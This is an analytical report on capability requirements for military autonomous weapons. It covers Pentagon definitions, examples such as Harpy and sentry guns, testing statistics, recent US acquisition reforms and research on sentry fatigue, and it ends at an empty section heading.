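# Capability requirements for military autonomous systems and the role of general intelligence

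## What autonomous weapons and general intelligence are

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage (use force against) targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades, and many are fairly simple machines. General intelligence is the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks and situations across many domains, including ones the designers did not foresee. A weapon can be autonomous without general intelligence, but it is much harder to settle whether it can also fight well and lawfully without it. The answer depends on what the weapon has to do and where.

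An early and much-quoted discussion of whether robots would make better soldiers than humans appeared in The New York Times in February 2005. In *A New Model Army Soldier Rolls Closer to Battle*, Weiner (2005) quoted Gordon Johnson, who led robotics work at a research center of US Joint Forces Command, a since-disbanded headquarters that developed ways for the services to fight together. Johnson thought robots would do a better job than humans because they don't get hungry, and he added, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders."

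Johnson had already led a study for the command called "Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop". U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Military Robots of the Future* (2003), a press release about the study, gives its central forecast that networked autonomous robots might be the norm on the battlefield by 2025. They would react faster than people, sense more, cost less and never tire. AFCEA's *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, an article in a military communications magazine, presents Johnson's account of how tactics would change. Unlike soldiers, robots would keep advancing under artillery fire and would not leave the fight to carry a wounded comrade. Planners commonly treat a human force as no longer effective once it has lost 35 percent of its strength, but an enemy would have to destroy every machine in a robot force.

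Johnson was more careful than the famous quotation suggests. When asked about a robot that destroys a school bus instead of a nearby tank, Johnson told Weiner that the military would not hand over that decision until it was confident the robot could make it. Johnson also set conditions for using the machines at all, including that they serve national security at least as well as humans do. The command's own release listed artificial intelligence and power supplies among the biggest challenges ahead.

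Johnson also expected robots to carry out many infantry missions by 2015. That did not happen, mainly because robots struggled on unfamiliar ground. In March 2004, 15 robot vehicles set off on a 142-mile race across the Mojave Desert for a Pentagon prize, and within four hours every one had crashed or failed. More than a decade later, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) found that most ground robots could navigate by themselves only in places that had been mapped beforehand and changed little, which suited them to guarding perimeters and hauling supplies. Cost overruns also ended Future Combat Systems, the Army's huge robotics and networking program. As for the 2025 forecast, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as still not in widespread development.

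### One attack, step by step

One common military model divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A machine can take over some of these steps and leave the rest to people, so "taking the human out of the loop" can refer to more than one change. Suppose a force wants to destroy a mobile missile launcher.

1. **Find.** Sensors sweep an area, and an analyst or a program flags something that might be a launcher. Software can do this crudely or well. Around 2017 the small ScanEagle drone flagged objects at sea by separating water from everything that was not water.
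2. **Fix.** Someone or something works out what the object is and exactly where it is. Recognition software compares the sensor data with stored signatures, such as the shape and height of a vehicle.
3. **Track.** The launcher drives off, and a sensor has to follow it. Machines are good at this, particularly when the target is too fast or too distant for a human eye.
4. **Target.** A commander decides whether to attack, with which weapon and at what moment. This step holds most of the judgment: whether the launcher is worth a missile, who is standing near it, whether the orders cover it. A machine can replace the commander here only by applying criteria that people wrote earlier.
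5. **Engage.** The weapon flies to the target and strikes. Seekers in missiles have long handled the last stretch without help.
6. **Assess.** Someone checks whether the launcher is really destroyed and whether to strike again. Surveillance drones such as the US Navy's Triton can supply the images.

So a machine can do at least part of the work at every step. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists uses of AI in autonomous aircraft that run from navigation through target selection and weapons release to damage assessment. The share of the chain that militaries hand over varies. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 154 military systems with some automated targeting. In 50, the software only advised a person, who decided whether to fire. Another 49 could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement, and for 31 more the public record was unclear.

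It also matters which step the machine performs. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified is much less worrying than one that finds the target itself and then hands it to a person to track. That seems right, because in the first case a person has already judged the object and the machine only has to track it, while in the second the person starts from the machine's identification.

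### The Pentagon's three categories

The most widely used classification turns on step four. It comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that also sets rules for testing and review. (In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days; the definitions here are those of the January 2023 text. Which definition a treaty should use is a separate dispute.)

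A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries a warhead and crashes into its target, fit this definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, its guidance could pursue a selected target even after the data link failed, but an operator did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. Fire-and-forget missiles are also semi-autonomous. Such weapons may perform many tasks themselves, including tracking the target and timing the shot, as long as a person chose what to hit.

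An *operator-supervised weapon system* is an autonomous weapon that an operator watches and can stop. The standard example is Phalanx, the rapid-firing gun that defends warships against incoming missiles at short range. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that crews generally keep such defensive systems under supervision and use the autonomous mode only when an attack leaves people too little time to respond.

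An *autonomous weapon system* in the full sense selects and engages targets without further action by an operator, whether or not anyone is watching. Supervised weapons are therefore a subset of autonomous ones, and describing the categories as three successive levels obscures this. Harpy, an Israeli weapon that targets radars, is an example of an autonomous weapon that operates without supervision.

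The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense uses it to mean a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a given model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon after a particular formation has selected the targets, but if the operator sends it after any tank of a given model, the weapon selects them. Just Security describes a case that is harder to classify. Reconnaissance spots a formation of tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group.

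The categories describe how a force uses a weapon as much as what the weapon can do. Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator in a supervising role. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. The same hardware could fall into any of the three categories, depending on the orders and the settings.

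### Harpy: autonomy with little intelligence

Harpy is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) has sold it for decades, and its sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), advertises it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Crews can launch it without knowing where the target is, which IAI presents as one of its main selling points.

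Before launch, people decide where Harpy may search, for how long and for what kind of target. Harpy then leaves its canister, flies to the area by satellite navigation or along a programmed route, and switches on a seeker that detects radar emissions. If a hostile radar comes on nearby, Harpy attacks it. When there are several candidates, it may rank them by rules loaded in advance, and if the preferred targets do not appear, it goes on to secondary ones. Harpy destroys itself in the strike, so someone else has to assess the result.

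Harpy is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, because no operator picks the radar it attacks, and the operator may not know that the radar exists. But it needs little intelligence. Engineers can describe a hostile radar's signal beforehand, and Harpy identifies its target only by that signal. The signal doesn't show whether the antenna stands in a field or beside a clinic, so avoiding the clinic depends on the people who choose the area Harpy searches.

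A weapon can gain better sensors without gaining autonomy. Harop, the larger successor to Harpy, carries a camera and a satellite link that let an operator select targets while the weapon circles, according to FlightGlobal. Harop also has an autonomous mode, but Azerbaijan reportedly kept an operator in the loop when it used the weapon in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016, which gave Harop less autonomy there than Harpy has.

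Boulanin and Verbruggen use the landmine to illustrate the most basic kind of control system, a single if-then rule that detonates the mine if the weight on it lies between two values. The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive, but a mine "selects" its victim without an operator, and many scholars count it as an autonomous weapon.

### Why autonomy and intelligence come apart

Some people think the definition is wrong because it includes landmines, and they argue that autonomy should mean more than a pressure plate. The British defence ministry took a similar view in 2017, when it reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Harpy would not be autonomous by that standard, and Britain could declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any. The ministry has since softened the wording.

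Lundgren and Wood criticise both the broad and the stricter definitions. Read literally, the broad definition includes combat dogs, so they would limit it to machines. But they think the stricter definitions do more harm. Some count a weapon as autonomous only if it can alter its own rules in the field. Nobody could test such a weapon adequately, so it would be illegal to use, and the definition alone would settle the debate over whether autonomous weapons are legal. Lundgren and Wood also distinguish machine autonomy, which is acting without someone's immediate direction, from the moral autonomy of a person who makes choices and is responsible for them.

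Autonomy and intelligence are best treated separately, because a system can have much of one and little of the other. Autonomy concerns whether the operator or the machine selects the target. Intelligence concerns how well a system copes with situations it was not prepared for. Harpy has a great deal of autonomy but hardly any intelligence. MetaConstellation, a Palantir data platform that Wood and colleagues discuss, fuses satellite images, radar tracks and social media posts and takes questions in plain English. It therefore deals with far more varied material than Harpy does, but it has no authority to fire weapons.

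Intelligence comes in degrees. Engineers build a *narrow system* for a fixed set of tasks under stated conditions. Harpy and the software in Phalanx are both narrow. A narrow system can still be formidable at one task, such as air combat. The German company Helsing tested an AI pilot called Centaur in a Gripen fighter against a second Gripen flown by a human. The person aboard Centaur's aircraft was there only to supervise. Helsing says the software gained decades of virtual air combat experience in 24 hours.

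General intelligence is at the other end. In 1976, the computing pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set a demanding standard for it, the same scope that we see in human action. The Pentagon pursued something close to this through its Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar program that began in 1983 and ended ten years later, partly because general machine intelligence looked out of reach. Today's large language models are *general-purpose models*, meaning that developers train them broadly and people use them for many tasks. The generality of their intelligence is a separate question.

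Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that autonomy is feasible to the extent that developers can state the task as a mathematical problem and model the operating environment in advance. Hunting radars meets both conditions unusually well, but the work of Johnson's infantryman, who moves through a town without knowing what is around the next corner, meets neither.

### The law and the substitution question

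Destroying the right kind of object is only part of what a weapon's users owe. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, adds three rules that matter for every attack:

- *Distinction*: attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- *Proportionality*: they must not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
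- *Precautions*: they must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, including warning them where circumstances permit.

The people who launch Harpy, rather than the weapon itself, apply these rules when they choose a place and time in which any radar that comes on is very likely to be a lawful target and few civilians are near. Their judgment holds for as long as the situation stays roughly as they expected. If the situation changes, Harpy cannot make a new judgment.

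The virtues Johnson lists are endurance (freedom from hunger and fatigue), speed (fast reactions) and obedience (remembering orders and following them under fire). These are real military advantages, but they describe how reliably a machine carries on with what it was told to do and don't cover what happens when its instructions no longer fit.

The substitution question is for which tasks, and under which operating conditions, endurance, speed and obedience are enough. Operating conditions are the terrain, weather, targets, jamming and civilian presence for which a force specifies and tests a system. These qualities are enough when a narrow system that has them does the job to its users' standard, and people can make the remaining judgments, including legal ones, before launch or in time to intervene. They are not enough when doing the job properly requires coping with something that neither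 the designers nor the operators foresaw.

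## How militaries write capability requirements

A narrow system is good enough for a task if it meets the standard its users set, and armed forces put that standard in writing. A *capability requirement* specifies what a system must do, under what conditions and to what measured standard. For example, a requirement might be that a drone must destroy a moving armoured vehicle in four attacks out of five, in light smoke, while the enemy jams satellite navigation. A team with a test range could check this. Without the success rate and conditions, it would be only an aim, because no test could show that a drone had fallen short of it.

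### From the mission to the finished weapon

When a force wants to stop armoured vehicles before they reach its lines, planners should start from that mission rather than from a particular machine, because mines or artillery might do the job better. If they choose a small strike drone, they divide the mission into tasks and specify the operating conditions for each.

Then they set two values for each task. The minimum, which American documents call the threshold, is the performance below which the drone isn't worth buying. The desired value, or objective, is the point beyond which further improvement isn't worth the money. Between the two, engineers can trade one quality for another, such as a shorter range for a better camera. The most important measures are called *key performance parameters*, and a program that misses one risks cancellation.

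An invented specification for the drone might look like this:

| Task | Conditions | Minimum | Desired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an armoured vehicle | Day and dusk, light smoke, camouflage nets | 95% | 98% |
| Hold the lock | Vehicle moving among trees and buildings | 95% | 98% |
| Guide to the vehicle | Jammed satellite navigation, moderate wind | 95% | 98% |
| Detonate | Any angle of impact | 95% | 98% |
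| Avoid attacking anything else | Civilian trucks and tractors nearby | At most 1 wrong attack in 1,000 flights | At most 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers first test whether the drone meets the specification (developmental testing). Ordinary troops then use it in conditions as close to war as the force can arrange (operational testing). Lawyers also examine whether the force could use the drone lawfully. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to conduct this review for every new weapon. The drone should reach combat units only after both tests and the legal review.

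Some requirements for autonomous weapons are hard to put in a table. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) of CNA, a research organisation that serves the US Navy, tried to do so for ethics and law. They reviewed hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons and identified 565 possible risks, each phrased as a question. An acquisition team can turn a question into a "shall statement" for a contract. For example, "Can the operator stop the weapon?" might become "The drone shall break off its attack within two seconds of the operator's order." Stumborg and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to make such provisions a mandatory key performance parameter.

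This works well for anything a tester can time or count, but less well for the protection of civilians, which is also among their 13 categories of risk. Testers can count how often a drone attacks an ambulance, but only if the test includes one. Any list of tasks and conditions covers only the situations its writers imagined. Such a list suits narrow systems, but no one can write a complete one for testing general intelligence.

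### Why 90 percent at each step is not enough

Suppose an early version of the drone recognises its target 90 percent of the time. It holds its lock on 85 percent of the targets it recognises, guides correctly to 90 percent of those, and detonates in 95 percent of the attacks that get that far. The chance that a whole attack succeeds is the product of the four:

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.65

About one attack in three fails, even though each step's success rate looks respectable. If the force requires 80 percent overall and all four steps are equally reliable, each step must succeed about 95 percent of the time (the fourth root of 0.80). Fixing only the weakest step, keeping the lock, would not meet the requirement, because a drone that never lost its lock would still succeed only 77 percent of the time.

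The average can also hide a weakness. Suppose half of the test flights took place in clear air, where the drone recognised and held every target. In the other half, in smoke, it recognised 80 percent of the targets and held its lock on about 66 percent of those. The overall rates for the two steps are still 90 and 85 percent, but the drone now succeeds in about 86 percent of attacks in clear air and 45 percent in smoke. An enemy who learns this will use smoke as a defence. A commander can therefore learn very little from a percentage given without operating conditions.

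A success rate also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. It counts a drone that loses its lock and drops into a field, wasting money, the same as one that locks on to a tractor and may kill a farmer. Attacks on the wrong target need their own limit, which is much harder to test. Fourteen hits in a row are enough to give 95 percent confidence that a drone succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it attacks the wrong target on fewer than one flight in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 flights without a wrong attack. Few programs can afford that, so they rely on simulation. Like the test range, simulation covers only the scenes that someone thought to include.

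### Scales of autonomy

A requirement might also state how autonomous the system should be. In the 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology led work on a framework for measuring autonomy, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). ALFUS rates a system on the complexity of its mission and environment and on its independence from humans.

Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting weapon, would rate high on independence and low on mission complexity, because it makes one kind of attack on one kind of target. A bomb-disposal robot that a soldier steers through a collapsed house would rate low on independence but high on the difficulty of its surroundings. An average over the three axes might place both machines in the middle of the scale despite these differences.

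In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop designing systems by levels of autonomy. The board objected mainly that levels focus attention on the machine, when the result depends on how the machine and its operators share the work. That division of work also changes during a mission. No single level describes a strike drone that flies to an area by itself, waits for an operator to choose a vehicle, and then guides itself to the target. The board wanted designers to decide, for each function and phase of the mission, what the machine would do and what people would do.

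That advice seems right for requirements. A requirement for "level four autonomy" can't be tested until someone specifies what the machine must do at that level, and the number adds little after that.

### Testing and senior review in the United States

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons adds duties to the ordinary process. Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic testing, however the Pentagon buys it. Testers must gain enough confidence that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time, area and other limits that commanders intended, or else break off or request further input from an operator.

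This last rule in the directive covers much of what designers cannot foresee. It requires the weapon to stop or ask for help in a new situation, but not to understand it. A drone with a clock and a position fix can easily detect that it has run out of time or left its area, but detecting that a market has opened beside the target is much harder.

The directive does not set an acceptable failure rate, but leaves that number to officials and individual programs. It defines failure broadly, to include failures caused by decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Testing continues after the first operational trials because a software change can damage a safety feature that used to work.

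Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The officials examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review at the first stage. At the second, they need test results, a finished legal review and a system for monitoring changes in how and where troops use the weapon. They also check that the weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

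Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing or legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
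- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

Phalanx, the gun that defends warships against missiles, fits the second exemption. A new American weapon like Harpy would not fit any exemption, because it searches for targets without supervision. An approved weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

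It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice. The Pentagon created it in 2012, but Stumborg and colleagues reported in December 2021 that no one had yet put forward a weapon that needed it.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the British rules

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, show how a large program divides up its requirements. General Atomics and Anduril built the first two designs, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. In 2025 the Air Force published a combat radius of more than 700 nautical miles and a planned fleet of more than 1,000 aircraft. These are conventional requirements, which engineers can check with fuel figures and flight tests.

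RTX and Shield AI supply the software that flies the missions, which the Air Force buys separately from the aircraft. A government-owned architecture defines how software and aircraft connect, so the Air Force can in principle move a program from one jet to another or replace a supplier without buying new aircraft. However, a jet that passed its tests with one program must be tested again with the next. Air Force officials have said that a person will authorise the use of weapons. If so, the aircraft would count as semi-autonomous and wouldn't need the senior review. They generally would need it if the Air Force later added a mode in which the software chose targets.

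Britain's main rulebook, JSP 936, applies to artificial intelligence throughout defence, including software unrelated to weapons, while the American directive applies to autonomy in weapons, whether or not they use AI. The British rules build on five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Designated officers oversee how their parts of the organisation apply these principles, and they report on that work in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). The British approach has the advantage of covering a planning tool that steers a commander toward a bad target. However, it is easier to tell when the American directive applies, because officials can usually establish whether a weapon selects its own targets more easily than whether its software counts as AI.

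### The end of the joint requirements process

Until 2025, the American services sent major requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). A council of senior officers from all the services validated the requirements documents. The Congressional Research Service describes a faster route for urgent needs, which if unmet could lead to unacceptable loss of life or the failure of a critical mission.

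Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS on 20 August 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, this returned the setting of requirements to the services after 22 years. The order appears in the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), which also explains the replacement:

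- The council stops validating the services' own documents, except where the law requires it, and instead ranks the main operational problems facing the joint force each year.
- A new board, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, matches money to those problems.
- A new engineering group takes the problems to industry and runs experiments.
- A reserve fund pays for solutions that work.

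The services also had to review their own procedures. One result is the U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026).

The reform changes who approves a requirement and how quickly, but a service can still specify tasks, conditions and minimum values. Feinberg also wanted the reform to give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost, which needs care with autonomous weapons. Giving up some range to get a drone a year earlier may be sensible, but giving up some accuracy in telling trucks from tanks puts civilians at greater risk.

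The Pentagon had reason to want a faster system. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the department still struggled to deliver technology quickly and within budget. But GAO suggested requiring mature technologies, which means demanding evidence before a program goes ahead.

### Project Agincourt: competitions and combat trials

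On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, described their approach in a letter of 19 October. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and performance in combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop. West and Strasiser promised that new systems would not be "declared ready on paper". Regional commanders would choose their own mix of systems, because a war in the Pacific would require different ones from a war in Europe.

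There is a good case for using competitions instead of detailed written requirements. Drone warfare changes fast, and an enemy may field a new jammer before a committee finishes specifying resistance to the old one. Soldiers also discover faults that nobody writing the requirements anticipated. But a competition needs a scoring rule, which is itself a requirement. If companies are scored on vehicles destroyed per dollar, they will build for that.

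Rare errors are also hard to measure in combat. Troops can often count the vehicles they destroy, but they may never learn what a drone hit by mistake behind enemy lines. After a few hundred successful attacks, a military could know that a system is effective but still know little about how often it attacks the wrong target.

The directive also applies to combat trials. The Department of Defense defines fielding as placing a weapon, including a prototype, into operational use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments. An autonomous weapon outside the four exemptions therefore needs both senior approvals, or a waiver, before anyone tries it in combat. The Pentagon is revising the directive, so this could change.

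Project Agincourt is supposed to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a 30 November memo sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability.

It is unclear how much of this needs new law. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires statutory authorisation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the president can create the command under existing law, though its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. A Senate bill would set up a similar command with authority over operational testing. That might speed up trials, but a command created to spread these weapons would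 also help judge whether they work.

### What GAO found in ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026, offers rare evidence on whether project teams write safeguards into their requirements. GAO used six "Responsible AI" tenets as its standard, which the Pentagon adopted in 2021 and which cover areas such as governance, testing and the workforce. It asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

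EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that respondents for four of the ten Pentagon AI projects said none of their requirements matched the tenets. Six of the ten had identified risks in operational use. Seven expected continuous monitoring after deployment, while three didn't know whether there would be any. But nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

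These numbers support only modest conclusions. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true total was higher, so GAO looked at fewer than 3 percent of them and warned against generalising. The organisations also supplied the answers themselves. In WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. A project can fail to match the tenets and still have sound requirements for accuracy or reliability. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, because a system that performs well in tests may get worse as the enemy and the surroundings change, and the organisation needs to monitor it to notice.

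The Pentagon also has few people to help. Military Times reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) that the Responsible AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's implementation plan were unfinished in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. None of these gaps can be due to Project Agincourt. The survey answers can't be due to the end of JCIDS either, because GAO closed its survey on 14 August 2025, six days before Hegseth and Feinberg issued the order ending it.

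## Endurance and the accumulation of errors

Endurance is the easiest to specify of the three virtues Gordon Johnson saw in robots, because a tester can measure it with a clock. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018) lists round-the-clock operation among the advantages of AI over human effort. Soldiers need food and sleep, so a force needs several of them to staff one post continuously. They also lose concentration, usually long before they need to sleep.

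### What a tireless sentry replaces

Guard duty is mostly waiting. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for an American nuclear weapons laboratory, notes that sentries often stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant.

Psychologists began to study this problem during the Second World War. British airmen searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips on their radar screens as a patrol went on, although they were well trained and had every reason to pay attention. Norman Mackworth began work on the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). He built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice as far, and the watcher had to press a key.

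Mackworth published the results in 1948. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes.

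Urging watchers to concentrate made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance did help. Researchers still disagree about why detection declines during a watch. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one, or just stop looking. False alarms often fall along with correct detections, which fits the second and third explanations better than the first. An armed sentry on a long watch may therefore miss more intruders without raising more false alarms.

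Soldiers with rifles do somewhat better than Mackworth's watchers. McBride, Johnson and colleagues (2001), in *Effects of Intermittent Stimuli on Marksmanship and Vigilance During Simulated Sentry Duty*, tested 11 soldiers in three-hour sessions with 12 targets every half hour. Half the targets were friendly, marked by a small red light. The soldiers took longer to notice targets as time passed, but they detected just as many, told friend from foe as well as before and shot as accurately. But each target stayed up for six seconds, so the result may not hold for an intruder who shows himself only briefly.

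Tiredness can also affect the decision to fire. Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017) tested 20 infantry soldiers in a live-fire experiment, reported in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*. The soldiers did a tiring computer task for 49 minutes on one day and watched a documentary for the same length of time on another. After each, they shot at targets that appeared for 0.6 seconds, and had to hold fire on one target in five. Their rate of shoot-or-don't-shoot errors was 48 percent after the tiring task and 32 percent after the documentary, while their aim was equally good. Both rates are high because the exercise forced the soldiers to shoot fast, so they don't show how often real guards shoot the wrong person. But the difference suggests that a machine that never tires could avoid some bad decisions as well as some missed intruders.

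See also cautions that people are better than machines at noticing subtle differences and at responding to rare events, which are a large part of why a sentry is posted. Automation, See adds, moves human error from the operator to the designer. Unlike the mistakes a tired guard makes at the end of a watch, a designer's mistake is present in every copy of the machine from the start.

### Who fires a sentry gun

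Sentry guns are turrets that automatically detect and track people. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models in 2017, and in practice all three left the decision to shoot to a person.

The best-known sentry gun is the SGR-A1, which Samsung developed for South Korea. Its cameras and infrared sensors watch an area and alert an operator when a person enters it. The operator then takes over, speaks to the intruder through the gun's audio equipment, and decides whether to fire. Each gun reportedly needs at least two people, an operator and a commander. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that, contrary to press accounts, South Korea never fielded the SGR-A1 in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, because the 1953 armistice bars such weapons there. The army tried it in Afghanistan and Iraq and had retired it by 2017. Israel's Sentry Tech, which guarded the Gaza border, worked in much the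 same way.

The third model, the Super aEgis II, came closer to autonomy. The South Korean company DODAAM originally designed it to carry out every step itself, including a spoken warning. Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. The company said all its users had chosen this mode, which gave them the endurance of the sensors without letting the gun fire on its own.

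Their caution made sense because these guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement. The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, and the Super aEgis II could sense explosives under clothing, but neither could tell a civilian from a soldier.

### The robot that held a crossroads for 45 days

The Droid TW 12.7 is a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. NC13, a Ukrainian unit that specialises in ground robots, reportedly used one to defend a crossroads for 45 days in 2025. The unit's commander said the robot filled positions that would normally take three to six soldiers, according to Antena 3's *Soldații ruși, ținuți șase săptămâni la distanță de o ”armă secretă*.

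Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that a human operator about 10 kilometres away fired the Droid's gun after aerial drones had spotted Russian troops and someone had confirmed the threat. The Droid's AI helps it drive over rough ground, according to LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks*. The robot therefore had some autonomy in movement but none in choosing targets, so it was not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

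The robot also left the crossroads regularly during the 45 days. Antena 3 reports that it left every two days for about four hours of servicing, which would have made it available for at most 92 percent of the time. In Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, the unit's commander says instead that it went forward each day and withdrew to cover each evening, which would have left the crossroads without it every night. The unit, its parent corps and the manufacturer supplied most of the published details, and all three have reason to advertise the robot. One machine could plausibly have replaced a small infantry team for six weeks, but 45 days is the length of the whole operation, including the time the gun was away from the crossroads.

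People also operate the guns on other Ukrainian ground robots. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* reports that Reuters journalists watched NC13 operators fire a machine gun from a command centre with game-style controllers. The case for these machines, "They don't need food, they don't need water," is almost the same as Johnson's in 2005. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack in which operators used two armed ground vehicles and three aerial drones to kill five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines.

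### Batteries, ammunition and radio links

Battery charge and ammunition limit how long a robot can fight. A Ukrainian army spokesperson told Washington Technology that there was "never enough" battery charge, and that crews either fit larger batteries or equip each robot with two to four of them. The spokesperson said there was never enough ammunition either. The Droid carries 300 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, and its gun would use them up in less than a minute of continuous fire.

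Servicing takes time and people. The crew that maintained the Droid worked almost four kilometres behind the front. The robot travelled at about seven kilometres an hour, so the drive took over half an hour each way. While it was away, something else had to cover the crossroads.

The radio link also limits endurance. If an operator does all the firing, the gun is useless once the link fails, however much charge and ammunition remain. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, says that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. The remaining risk gives armed forces a reason to let the machine fire by itself, and then no person can catch its errors before it fires.

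The enemy also limits endurance. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported that Russian drones defeated the robots' attack. However, NC13's commander said that Russian troops never hit the Droid and never realised that it was a robot.

Because of these limits, a "tireless" robot still depends on technicians, drone pilots and operators who work in shifts. The operators also show Mackworth's decline if they have to stare at a quiet screen. It is better to have sensors monitor the area and alert a person when something moves, as the SGR-A1 did, though the person then has to judge each alert properly.

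### How rare errors add up

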